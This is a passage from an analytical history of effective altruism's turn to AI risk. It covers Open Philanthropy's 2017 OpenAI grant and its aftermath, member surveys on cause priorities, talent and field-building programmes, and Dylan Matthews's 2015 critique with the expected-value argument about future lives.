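He made the case for funding in a second post that month, while Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough for a small chance to matter. His biggest reservation had been about tractability, because transformative AI might be more than 100 years away and work done now might be useless by then. He now thought this objection much weaker if the technology might arrive within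 20 years. He also thought that funding more people to study the problem could help even if their first results did not.

For the first year, Open Philanthropy planned to commit senior staff time more than money, because staff time was scarcer. To test its views on outsiders, staff asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well for a conversation, looking particularly for critics, and 25 talked to them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This is only mildly reassuring, because a few prominent researchers they suspected of being sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who talked had not spent much time on the question. Karnofsky also said he worried that his advisers and the movement might form an "echo chamber".

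### The terms of the OpenAI grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a more ambitious proposal, which the two organisations agreed in March 2017:

- Open Philanthropy would give $10 million a year for three years as general support.
- Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board of directors.
- He and one other board member would jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

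Open Philanthropy donated the money and received no shares. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but its case for the grant depended on the partnership.

Open Philanthropy believed that safety research would need to be done at the labs where AI was advancing fastest, and that those labs could make the subject respectable. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description, largely because its technical advisers thought so. It expected that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. Someone working closely with OpenAI could respond to events, whereas a grant for one line of research would be a bet on one scenario. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and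 to encourage work on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

The two organisations had disagreed about openness. When OpenAI started, it stressed that AI should be spread as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI later wrote that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement, though it said new ones would not surprise it.

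Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was about one and a half times Farquhar's estimate of what the whole AI safety field spent on safety work in 2016, which was $6.6 million. But the grant could pay for anything OpenAI did, and OpenAI mostly did general AI research. Farquhar's method would count only OpenAI's safety researchers, at $300,000 each, so ten of them would have added $3 million a year to his total, whatever the size of the grant.

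OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent about $32 million in total. Open Philanthropy's yearly payment was equal to nearly a third of that. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing too large a share of any group's funding, but it was comfortable with this share because OpenAI had other significant sources of money.

### The relationships it disclosed

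Open Philanthropy disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Amodei had therefore helped form the forecast that made AI such a high priority, and now worked for the organisation receiving the money. Open Philanthropy had also relied on its technical advisers, without saying which ones, when it ranked OpenAI and DeepMind above other labs. It consulted several other organisations before deciding, including AI labs and safety groups. Two important judgements behind the grant still depended on a small circle of advisers, at least one of whom had a personal interest in the result, though this does not show that friendship decided the grant.

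Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, so readers could take them into account. In August 2017, five months after the grant, it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with its partner organisations.

### Did OpenAI make humanity less safe?

Soon after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman attacked it in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He thought that well-meaning people had funded the thing most likely to worsen the problem they feared.

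The first possibility is that OpenAI's research brings superintelligent AI closer. Hoffman argued that when DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it could stop and check its work if it came close to building something dangerous, but that it could not do so with a credible rival. Each team might worry that the other would release an unsafe system first, and might skip safety steps to get ahead. This matters most if AI can improve itself faster than people can correct it, since they might not recover from the first serious mistake. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help other developers who cared less about safety.

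Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI and FHI that work on the problem directly. He pointed out that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Russell's Berkeley centre combined. Those grants came to about $9.2 million, less than a third of the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky would also be spending much of his limited time for AI safety on OpenAI.

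Several commenters on the post disputed that it was a two-way race. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups before OpenAI existed. One reader, Andrew Schreiber, argued that DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had done far more than OpenAI to alarm Asian governments into competing. Others said that OpenAI was open mostly in name, and that researchers would take safety more seriously if they heard about it from a lab with strong technical results. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind. He was less convinced by assurances that OpenAI would keep dangerous work private, because its public statements seemed to contradict each other.

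Hoffman's argument about racing looks stronger now than it did in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and others then rushed to release rival products. But his argument is mostly about whether OpenAI should exist, and Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to get involved with a lab that already existed. Someone could accept the argument and still think a safety-minded board member was worth $30 million, if they believed the board member would change OpenAI's behaviour by more than the money sped up its research.

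Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later defended it. He was virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without Open Philanthropy, since it already existed and had other backers. Without the grant, he thought, it would most likely have run short of money earlier and created its profit-making arm before 2019. He remembered Sam Altman's offer of a board seat as a friendly invitation, made without pressure, and hoped that the grant had slowed AI down. Critics replied that cutting-edge AI research is unpredictable, so $30 million buys more expensive experiments and more chances of a breakthrough. Neither side can show what would have happened without the grant, and Moskovitz was judging his own gift.

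### What the Musk trial revealed about 2017 and 2018

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and others in 2024 for abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Emails from as early as 2015 became public as evidence, and The Verge collected many of them in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The emails show that OpenAI's founders were fighting over control soon after Karnofsky joined its board.

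In 2017 Musk and the other founders considered creating a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, the plan would have given Musk a majority interest and the right to fill four of 12 board seats. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would have had one each. Musk testified that he expected his majority to shrink quickly as others invested.

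OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave a harsher account in his opening statement. He told jurors that Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI and merge it with Tesla, and had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million during the discussions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Next Web quoted Savitt as saying that the other founders refused to let one person control the technology. These are one side's claims, but Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom, described emails that support the claim about the pause in donations. Musk left the board in February 2018.

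Five million dollars a quarter is $20 million a year, twice what Open Philanthropy was giving. Open Philanthropy had been comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other funding, but within months the largest known donor was withholding his. Open Philanthropy's payments therefore probably mattered more than it had expected. That would strengthen the critics' claim that the grant helped OpenAI advance, and would also fit Moskovitz's view that OpenAI would have needed investors sooner without it.

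Press reports of the trial focus on Musk, Altman and Microsoft, and do not establish what Karnofsky did on the board in those months. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of the $38 million he gave in its early years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury ruled in OpenAI's favour on 18 May 2026.

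### How the grant turned out

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to follow up by asking whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. It also planned a fuller review after three years, to decide whether OpenAI had become a significant positive force for safety or whether Karnofsky's involvement was helping it to become one. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published that review, so outsiders have to rely on later events and a few remarks by the people involved.

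Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance. By May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer put the company's value at $852 billion, which few people would have predicted when OpenAI was a nonprofit spending $32 million a year. OpenAI's growth made a seat on its board worth far more than the $30 million grant, and it also means that any extra speed the grant gave OpenAI could have mattered a great deal.

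There is much less evidence that the partnership changed what OpenAI did. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky made room on the board for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged other leaders to think about them. He added that a board member's influence is always hard to establish and that legal limits might prevent anyone from sharing more. In April 2018, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. This promise would have addressed Hoffman's worry about a race, but the timing alone doesn't show that Karnofsky influenced it.

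In January 2023 Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world. He agreed that faster progress left less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would probably have taken its place. He also said that helping to govern it early on had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision that had gone differently because he was there. He had a financial interest in the subject, having disclosed that his wife held shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

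The record is worst on agreement with OpenAI's leaders, whom Open Philanthropy had described as "highly value-aligned" with it. Dario Amodei left at the end of 2020 with Daniela, who had also come to work at OpenAI, and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021, with Olah as a co-founder. Christiano left OpenAI early that year to start a research nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's closest contacts at OpenAI had gone, and some of them were now building a competitor. People who see the grant as a failure can say that influence from inside OpenAI was not even enough to keep those contacts there. A defender could answer that OpenAI had given safety researchers the experience to start their own lab, though Hoffman would have seen another lab as more competition.

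Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, writes that Karnofsky resigned from the board in 2021 because his wife was helping to start a major competitor, Anthropic. There was no press release. When OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Helen Toner was joining the board, it did not mention Karnofsky. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had helped to establish with a $55 million grant. Loeber infers from these connections that Karnofsky chose her as his successor, and the Wikipedia article *Helen Toner* states that he invited her to replace him. The published terms of the 2017 grant gave the seat to Karnofsky and did not mention a successor.

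On 17 November 2023 directors Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo used the board's legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley then left the board.

Many commentators blamed effective altruism, since Toner and McCauley both had ties to the movement. Toner had also co-written a paper that autumn praising Anthropic's approach to safety, and Altman had confronted her about it. But the directors' public complaint was about Altman's honesty, and Toner's past job at Open Philanthropy is not evidence that the organisation had any part in the decision. People outside the movement also had doubts about Altman. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever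 and OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

By then Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy. Berger (2024) announced his departure in April 2024 in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic the following year. Christiano, his former housemate and adviser, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI.

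## Surveys and careers: how members ranked AI risk and how some came to work on it

Others in the movement besides Karnofsky also came to take AI more seriously. Volunteers surveyed effective altruists in 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2018 and asked which causes they favoured. Global poverty came first among single causes every time. AI was fifth of ten causes in 2014 and second in 2018, although the question had changed in between. Support for AI as a cause was strongest among the most involved members, and some of them went on to work in the field.

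### Four surveys and two questions

Two small groups, .impact (later Rethink Charity) and Charity Science, opened the first survey in May 2014. About 2,400 people opened the page, and 813 of them said they could, however loosely, be described as effective altruists. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, reported how many supported each cause. People could tick as many causes as they liked, so a tick for AI did not mean someone put it ahead of poverty.

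From 2015, respondents rated each cause on a scale from "top priority" down to deserving no resources. This was stricter than the 2014 question, so the 2014 figures can't be used to measure a trend in first choices.

| Year | Members | Measure | Global poverty | AI | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | Supports the cause | 71% | 41% | 36% |
| 2015 | 2,352 | Top priority | 37% | 9.4% at most | 9.4% at most |
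| 2017 | 1,837 | Top priority | 41% | 16% | less than AI |
| 2018 | about 2,600 | Top or near-top priority | 65% | 31% to 48% | 31% to 48% |

The 2014 percentages are shares of all 813 members, including any who skipped the question. The limit for 2015 comes from .impact's report that research on comparing causes, the second most popular first choice, got 9.4%. In 2018, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women made AI their top priority, which implies a little under a fifth overall.

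AI's share of first choices therefore seems to have risen from under a tenth to about a sixth between 2015 and 2017, though the true rise may be smaller. McCormick (2017), who wrote up the causes question for that year's survey, reported 601 first choices for poverty as nearly 41% of the total, so she must have excluded several hundred members who did not answer. If .impact included such people in its earlier figure, the comparable figure for AI in 2017 is 237 out of 1,837, or 13%.

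Opposition to funding work on AI risk fell more clearly. McCormick found that about 6% of members wanted the movement to spend nothing on it, down from about 16% in the earlier surveys.

The ranking also depends on how finely the organisers divided the causes. One reader complained that McCormick had split concern for the long-term future into AI and everything else, while counting health, education and economic aid together as poverty. The complaint was partly due to an error in McCormick's first chart, which showed near-top priorities instead of top ones. In the corrected figures, AI and other long-term risks together had 387 first choices, still fewer than poverty's 601. But when the organisers offered only four broad causes in 2019, 40% chose the long-term future and existential risk, and 32% chose global poverty.

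### Who answered

Most respondents were young, and most were men. The median age was 25 in 2014, 27 in 2017 and 28 in 2018. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 Community Demographics and Characteristics* (2018) attributes the increase mainly to existing members growing older. Men made up 75% of those who gave their sex in 2014, 73% in 2015, 70% in 2017 and 67% in 2018.

The 2015 survey did not ask about race. Of the 1,069 people who answered the question in 2017, 88.9% were white, 7.0% Asian, 3.3% Hispanic and 0.7% black, according to *Demographics II* (Gertsch and Barnett, 2017). Another 621 gave no answer, which alarmed some readers, but 554 people had taken a short version of the survey that left the question out.

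All four surveys relied on volunteers because there is no list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. The organisers posted links wherever they thought members would see them, and in 2017 they contacted more than 300 people and groups (McGeoch and Hurford 2017). McGeoch and Hurford gave an invented example of how this can mislead. Suppose one website has 500 members, all men, and 400 of them respond, while another has 1,000 members, all women, and only 100 respond. The sample is then 80% male, although men make up only a third of the movement.

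The risk of a skewed sample was greatest in 2014, when LessWrong put the survey on its main page and Giving What We Can did not email it to its members. About half of the respondents whose route to the survey the organisers could trace came through LessWrong. In a comment on .impact and Charity Science's summary, Gregory Lewis compared this to surveying Oxford's Christians when the Catholic priest is keen to help and the evangelical pastor declines. He would not have been surprised if the survey had over-represented LessWrong by 5%, or by a factor of three. Collecting more responses the same way would not have corrected this bias.

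The organisers replied that Facebook users and LessWrong readers chose similar causes. However, their table shows that 46% of the LessWrong group supported work on existential risk, compared with 34% of the people the organisers had contacted personally. It marks the differences between groups as highly significant, though the text reports none. The organisers also messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the main Facebook group, but only 28 took the survey. The 2014 results are safer to read as minimum counts. At least 332 people in the movement supported work on AI risk, but nobody knows what fraction of the movement they were.

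A change in who answered the survey does not seem to explain the rise in support for AI. The share of respondents from LessWrong, the most obvious possible cause, fell. LessWrong supplied only 19 of the 856 respondents in McGeoch and Hurford's tracking figures for 2017, and about 20 respondents in 2018 (Whetstone and Hurford 2018, *EA Survey 2018 Series*). The sample was also getting older and less male, and both changes should have reduced support for AI. In 2017, 53% of members younger than the median age rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 38% of older members.

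Other changes could have had the opposite effect. Many respondents in 2017 came from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with the rationalists who read LessWrong. Rethink Priorities' staff write in their later *Methodology* that they still do not know how much each group under-responds.

### People who answered twice

Hurford and Barnett (2017) partly avoided this problem by matching the answers of 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, so a change in the results could not come from a change in who was answering. Over the two years, 36 of them raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it, a net gain of 29. Only 9 raised poverty in the same way and 17 lowered it, a net loss of 8.

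First choices moved further. Thirty-five people stopped naming poverty as their top priority and 11 started. For AI, 24 started and 13 stopped.

This is the best evidence that individual members changed their minds, but the 184 were under a tenth of the 2015 respondents. They had also stayed in the movement and cared enough to fill in a long form again, so the group would not include anyone who left in 2016 because they were tired of hearing about AI.

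The same difficulty affects the link between involvement in the movement and giving priority to AI. In the 2018 survey, members of the movement's online forum were more likely than other respondents to make AI their top priority and less likely to choose poverty. So were people who had joined through 80,000 Hours or a personal contact. Those who came through Giving What We Can, which began with global poverty, showed the opposite pattern. People who hear more of the arguments may come to accept them, but people who already care about AI may also find more to do in the movement and stay longer. The survey organisers' statistical models explained no more than 17% of the variation in cause preferences, and the organisers advised readers to treat the pattern as tentative.

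In 2017, 63% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere. MIRI, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were all in the Bay Area, so their employees would have met effective altruists who were more focused on AI than those in most other cities.

In 2019 AI risk fell to third place, behind climate change. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* could not establish whether members had changed their minds or different people had answered. AI risk ranked first among causes in the *EA Survey 2024*.

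### What the leaders said they needed

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism also surveyed the heads and senior staff of organisations. Most of the 37 people in 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) answered at a leaders' forum in Oakland, California, that June. Eight worked for groups that studied AI or existential risk, including one person each from MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Three worked for animal groups. Only two came from GiveWell and Charity Science: Health, which worked on global poverty and health.

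A group chosen this way was likely to favour AI more than the members did, whatever questions they were asked. Critics said the leaders were out of step with the movement. Defenders answered that anyone could take the members' survey, so it was unclear how much weight its results deserved. The leaders' opinions are weak evidence of what most effective altruists believed, but the leaders decided whom to hire and which programmes to run.

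They were also the main source for the claim that the movement had a talent constraint, meaning that its organisations lacked suitable people more than money. This reversed some of the movement's best-known advice, which was to "earn to give" by taking a well-paid job in order to donate. In 2014, 214 of the members surveyed planned to do this, while 166 planned to do research and 91 to work for a nonprofit. Once Open Philanthropy was making multimillion-dollar grants, a programmer's donations mattered less to MIRI or FHI than before, and the programmer might be more useful as an employee.

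80,000 Hours asked organisations how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years, and some answers ran to millions of dollars. These figures are for someone the organisation has already found, tested and trained, and the next applicant may be worth far less to it. The organisations didn't have to pay the sums they named, and with only a few dozen respondents, one or two huge answers can pull up the average. An organisation can value its staff very highly and still hire slowly, because its senior people have little time to choose and train new ones.

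### Routes into the field

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, told an audience of effective altruists in 2017 why the organisation wanted more people working on AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) compared a world where transformative AI arrives and hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about it with a world where experts have been criticising each other's work for years. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second. A funder can't test which grants improved the outcome, but it can at least measure whether a field is growing. Dewey admitted that growth might turn out to be the wrong aim.

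He was much more confident about technical research than about strategy. University machine learning departments already had people with the right skills, and Open Philanthropy could reach them by paying professors, supporting students and holding workshops. For strategy, he wanted people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, but he knew of no academic field that produced them and said, "We're not really sure how to build this field."

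Besides the PhD fellowship he was planning, there were several less formal ways in:

- **Career advice.** 80,000 Hours published guides and coached people individually. In the 2018 survey, people it had coached rated AI higher and poverty lower than others did, though they may have asked for coaching because they were already interested in AI.
- **Conferences.** Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, introduced newcomers to researchers and to organisations that were hiring.
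- **Fellowships at the institutes.** MIRI had run summer fellowships since its early years. A donor who reviewed the field's history personally knew two people who traced their full-time work on AI safety to them. FHI began a programme for research scholars in 2018.
- **Camps and summer schools.** The first AI Safety Camp, in 2018, put beginners into small teams to try a research project. The *September 2018 EA Newsletter* (2018) mentions another event, the Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague, where a student from Russell's Berkeley centre spoke.

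People with no publications could use a camp or a summer fellowship to find out, without a large commitment, whether they were good at the work, but these programs could not create jobs for them afterwards.

### Many applicants, few hires

Jobs were hard to get despite the talent constraint. In 2018, more than 180 people applied for Open Philanthropy's seven fellowships. Later applicants had similar trouble. Ryan Kidd, who now helps lead MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, was turned down by FHI and another research group before he joined the programme's pilot round.

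80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* tries to reconcile the two complaints. Some jobs in the field draw hundreds of applicants, but usually only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and they tend to get several offers. The second-best candidate may be much weaker than the best, so a post can stay empty even though many people want it.

This explanation is plausible, and it makes the slogan much less useful as career advice. A shortage of exceptional researchers gives an ordinary good applicant little reason to apply. The employer also decides who counts as suitable, so applicants cannot check whether the standard is reasonable. No estimate of what a hire is worth includes the losses of people who retrained for the field and then found no place in it.

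The shortage may also be in different jobs from the ones people want. 80,000 Hours describes a policy institute that received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it was looking for someone to help run it. Two organisations that train newcomers estimate that the field will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 people for other kinds of work. These examples suggest that "talent" was always too broad a word for what the field lacked, though they are recent, and the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025.

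### Three people at a conference in 2015

The journalist Dylan Matthews went to his first Effective Altruism Global in 2015 and came away worried by how much of the talk was about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he recalled three people he had met there.

Chris Olah was working on AI at Google. He went on to more or less found mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute, and then co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell was writing a philosophy PhD and now shapes the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal and later founded Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research.

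Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full-time when Matthews met them. Their careers show that the movement's conferences brought together people who would later matter in the field, some of them years before they entered it, and that the field took in people from outside computer science research. Olah, by contrast, already worked in machine learning. He was also one of the friends whose technical judgement Karnofsky relied on in 2016, so he and the movement's largest funder influenced each other.

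This evidence does not show what the conference changed. Matthews does not say that any of the three chose their career because of it, and people who go to a conference full of talk about AI are likely already interested in AI.

The selection of these three people is also a problem. Matthews says he does not remember everyone he met, and a conversation with someone who later co-founded Anthropic is much easier to remember than one with someone who spent two years on AI safety, failed to find a job and went back to software. Estimating the conference's effect would require a full list of attendees, what became of each, and a similar group who did not attend. Matthews also now works for Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of this work. His article is therefore not an outsider's assessment, though he is open about the connection and admits he was wrong in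 2015.

### Coefficient Giving's survey of influences

To get better evidence than anecdotes, Coefficient Giving ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 asking people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks what had led them there. The people surveyed included staff at AI companies, research groups and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that funds training and recruitment, published some of the results.

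Respondents listed the four influences they thought most important to their careers. They wrote these in their own words, so the team did not put its own grantees' names in front of them. In 2023, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. These are some of the answers from the 329 respondents:

| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
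| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and its regional conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

80,000 Hours cites this survey as evidence that field-building works. It says that over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. This is close to Bergal's result, but it omits that she counted only projects her own team was funding. By 2023 these included 80,000 Hours, the conferences and many university groups, so the 60% partly reflects how much of the movement the team paid for. The figure also doesn't show that the team's funding came before a project's influence, since someone whom 80,000 Hours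 won over in 2014 would still count.

Another weakness is that the rankings rely on people's memories. In the 2014 survey of members, only 45% of those who opened it through the LessWrong link said they had found it through LessWrong. Some had probably seen it in several places, and Hurford and colleagues also suspected faulty memory. Since people's accounts of how they reached a web page that day can differ from the tracking data, their rankings of what shaped a career over several years deserve some caution.

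Coefficient Giving also has an interest in the answer. It ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Many respondents worked in a small field where Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, and might have been inclined to mention projects it supported. The endorsement from 80,000 Hours is not independent, because 80,000 Hours is a grantee, came second in the table and thanks Bergal for comments on its article. Bergal points out that recruitment can do harm, for example by putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic or by giving power to the wrong people, but she thinks the good has outweighed the harm.

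The survey also left out the people who would be most useful for judging the programmes, such as those who joined a university group and lost interest, or who trained and were never hired. Matthews's three biographies have the same gap, though the survey covered a hundred times as many people.

Bergal adds eight career stories from people whose work she considers valuable. One is from Marius Hobbhahn, who was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, went through MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The book and the programmes very likely made some difference to his career.

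But another of the eight, Max Nadeau, had decided while still at school that human-level AI was coming and that someone should make sure it went well, though he did not know that anybody was working on it. The movement may have helped him more with contacts and speed than with motivation. Bergal also quotes a grantmaker who received a career grant and a fellowship, and who says he "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless". A list of top influences does not show whether a programme brought someone in two years early or whether they would never have come without it.

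80,000 Hours' estimate for BlueDot Impact, which has run courses on AI safety since 2021, shows how much this matters. Nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's more than 7,000 students now have full-time jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours supposes that the course made each of them about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. With the same number of former students in the field, the credit would be about ten careers if the true figure were 1%, and about 500 if it were 50%.

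## The argument over AI's place in the movement

Some admirers of effective altruism thought its focus on AI was a mistake. Dylan Matthews started the best-known argument about this in August 2015 with a Vox report on that summer's Effective Altruism Global conference. Around the same time, philosophers and economists complained that the movement ignored politics and institutions. Matthews has since decided that he was wrong about AI, but the movement can be right about AI's progress without having made AI safer.

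### The weekend at Google

The conference ran from 31 July to 2 August at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California. Matthews knew the movement mainly through people earning to give to global health charities, and he liked what he knew. His Vox report, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), credits GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence and praises effective altruists for taking farm animals seriously.

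The main panel, with Bostrom, Musk, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI, was about AI, and so were most of his conversations with other attendees. Several people told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He feared that a movement able to do a great deal for poor people and animals was getting distracted by a technology that did not exist.

Matthews also objected to how alike the attendees were. He described the movement as very white, very male and dominated by tech workers, and thought this helped explain its conclusions. In his view, computer science graduates had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. The movement's own surveys support his description of it as very white and very male. But a group's makeup is only a reason to check its argument more carefully, and can't show which step is wrong.

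Matthews also criticised "meta-charity", spending on the movement itself, for example to recruit members, in the hope of doing more good later. He warned that a movement could become very good at expanding without necessarily being good at helping anyone. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprints the passage. The two best-known replies to his report did not address this point, though it mattered more once Open Philanthropy began making large grants to the movement's own organisations.

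The report was read well beyond the movement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised it within days. Matthews himself says the report is also why later conferences were no longer on the record for journalists.

### The argument from 10⁵² lives

When Matthews questioned the focus on AI, people commonly told him that even a minute reduction in the risk was worth more than any work on poverty, because so many people might live in the future. The argument has five premises:

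1. People who might live in the future count as much as people alive now, or at least not vastly less.
2. There could be an enormous number of them. Bostrom's estimate is 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of 100 years each, if we learn to travel between solar systems and to run human minds on computers. (10⁵² is a 1 followed by 52 zeros.)
3. Human extinction would prevent all those lives.
4. A donor can pay for something today that makes extinction slightly less likely overall.
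5. We should do whatever has the highest expected value, however small the probabilities.

Bostrom allowed only a 1% chance that his estimate was right, and then considered cutting the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The sum goes like this:

- Expected future lives: 10⁵² × 0.01 = 10⁵⁰
- Cut in the risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- Expected lives saved: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

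Bostrom's published answer is a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on the movement's forum, a reader tried to repeat the calculation, got 10³⁰ and asked what he had missed. His figure was correct, and Bostrom's is ten billion times too low. Matthews then accidentally lowered it further by writing that the cut would save 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people, where Bostrom had written 100 billion *times* as many.

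Neither slip changes the conclusion, which should worry anyone who relies on the argument. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing what a donor should do, improving it is almost pointless, and the donor has no ordinary way to find out if the reasoning has gone wrong.

Matthews illustrated the problem with a wizard who says that humanity is about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You are almost certain that he is lying. But with 10⁵² lives at stake, even a minute chance that he is telling the truth comes to 10³² expected lives by Matthews's reckoning, so you should pay him. By the same reasoning, you should pay anyone who can describe a large enough disaster. This is "Pascal's mugging", the objection Karnofsky had raised against some of MIRI's supporters in 2012. The name refers to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward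 is enough reason to believe in God.

Rejecting the fifth premise and ignoring very small probabilities is the obvious way to avoid the argument's conclusion, but it requires a cutoff, and any particular cutoff looks arbitrary. Effective altruists rely on expected value to justify their more sensible long shots, including those in Karnofsky's hits-based giving, where the chance of success might be 10%. Someone who accepts a gamble at 10% and refuses it at 10⁻²⁰ has to say roughly where expected-value reasoning stops working.

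Matthews attacked the fourth premise. He argued that giving MIRI $1,000 might reduce the probability of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ expected lives, or by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point, which would save a minute fraction of one life. He did not believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which was true. He also suspected that AI safety work might be self-defeating, because the main way to do it seemed to be more AI research, which could bring the danger closer.

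### Is the probability really that small?

Ryan Carey, a member of the movement who considered Matthews one of its best reporters, thought Matthews had misunderstood what AI researchers believed. Yudkowsky had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as a reason to give MIRI money. People also did not have to treat future people as fully equal to living ones, because even if each of the next dozen generations counted only a tenth as much as ours, together they would count for more.

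Matthews had doubted that human-level AI was possible, that intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, and that it would act as an agent rather than a tool. Carey's main point was that someone unsure about such questions should give probabilities closer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵. He also quoted Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, who put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, though nobody calls campaigning a Pascal's mugging.

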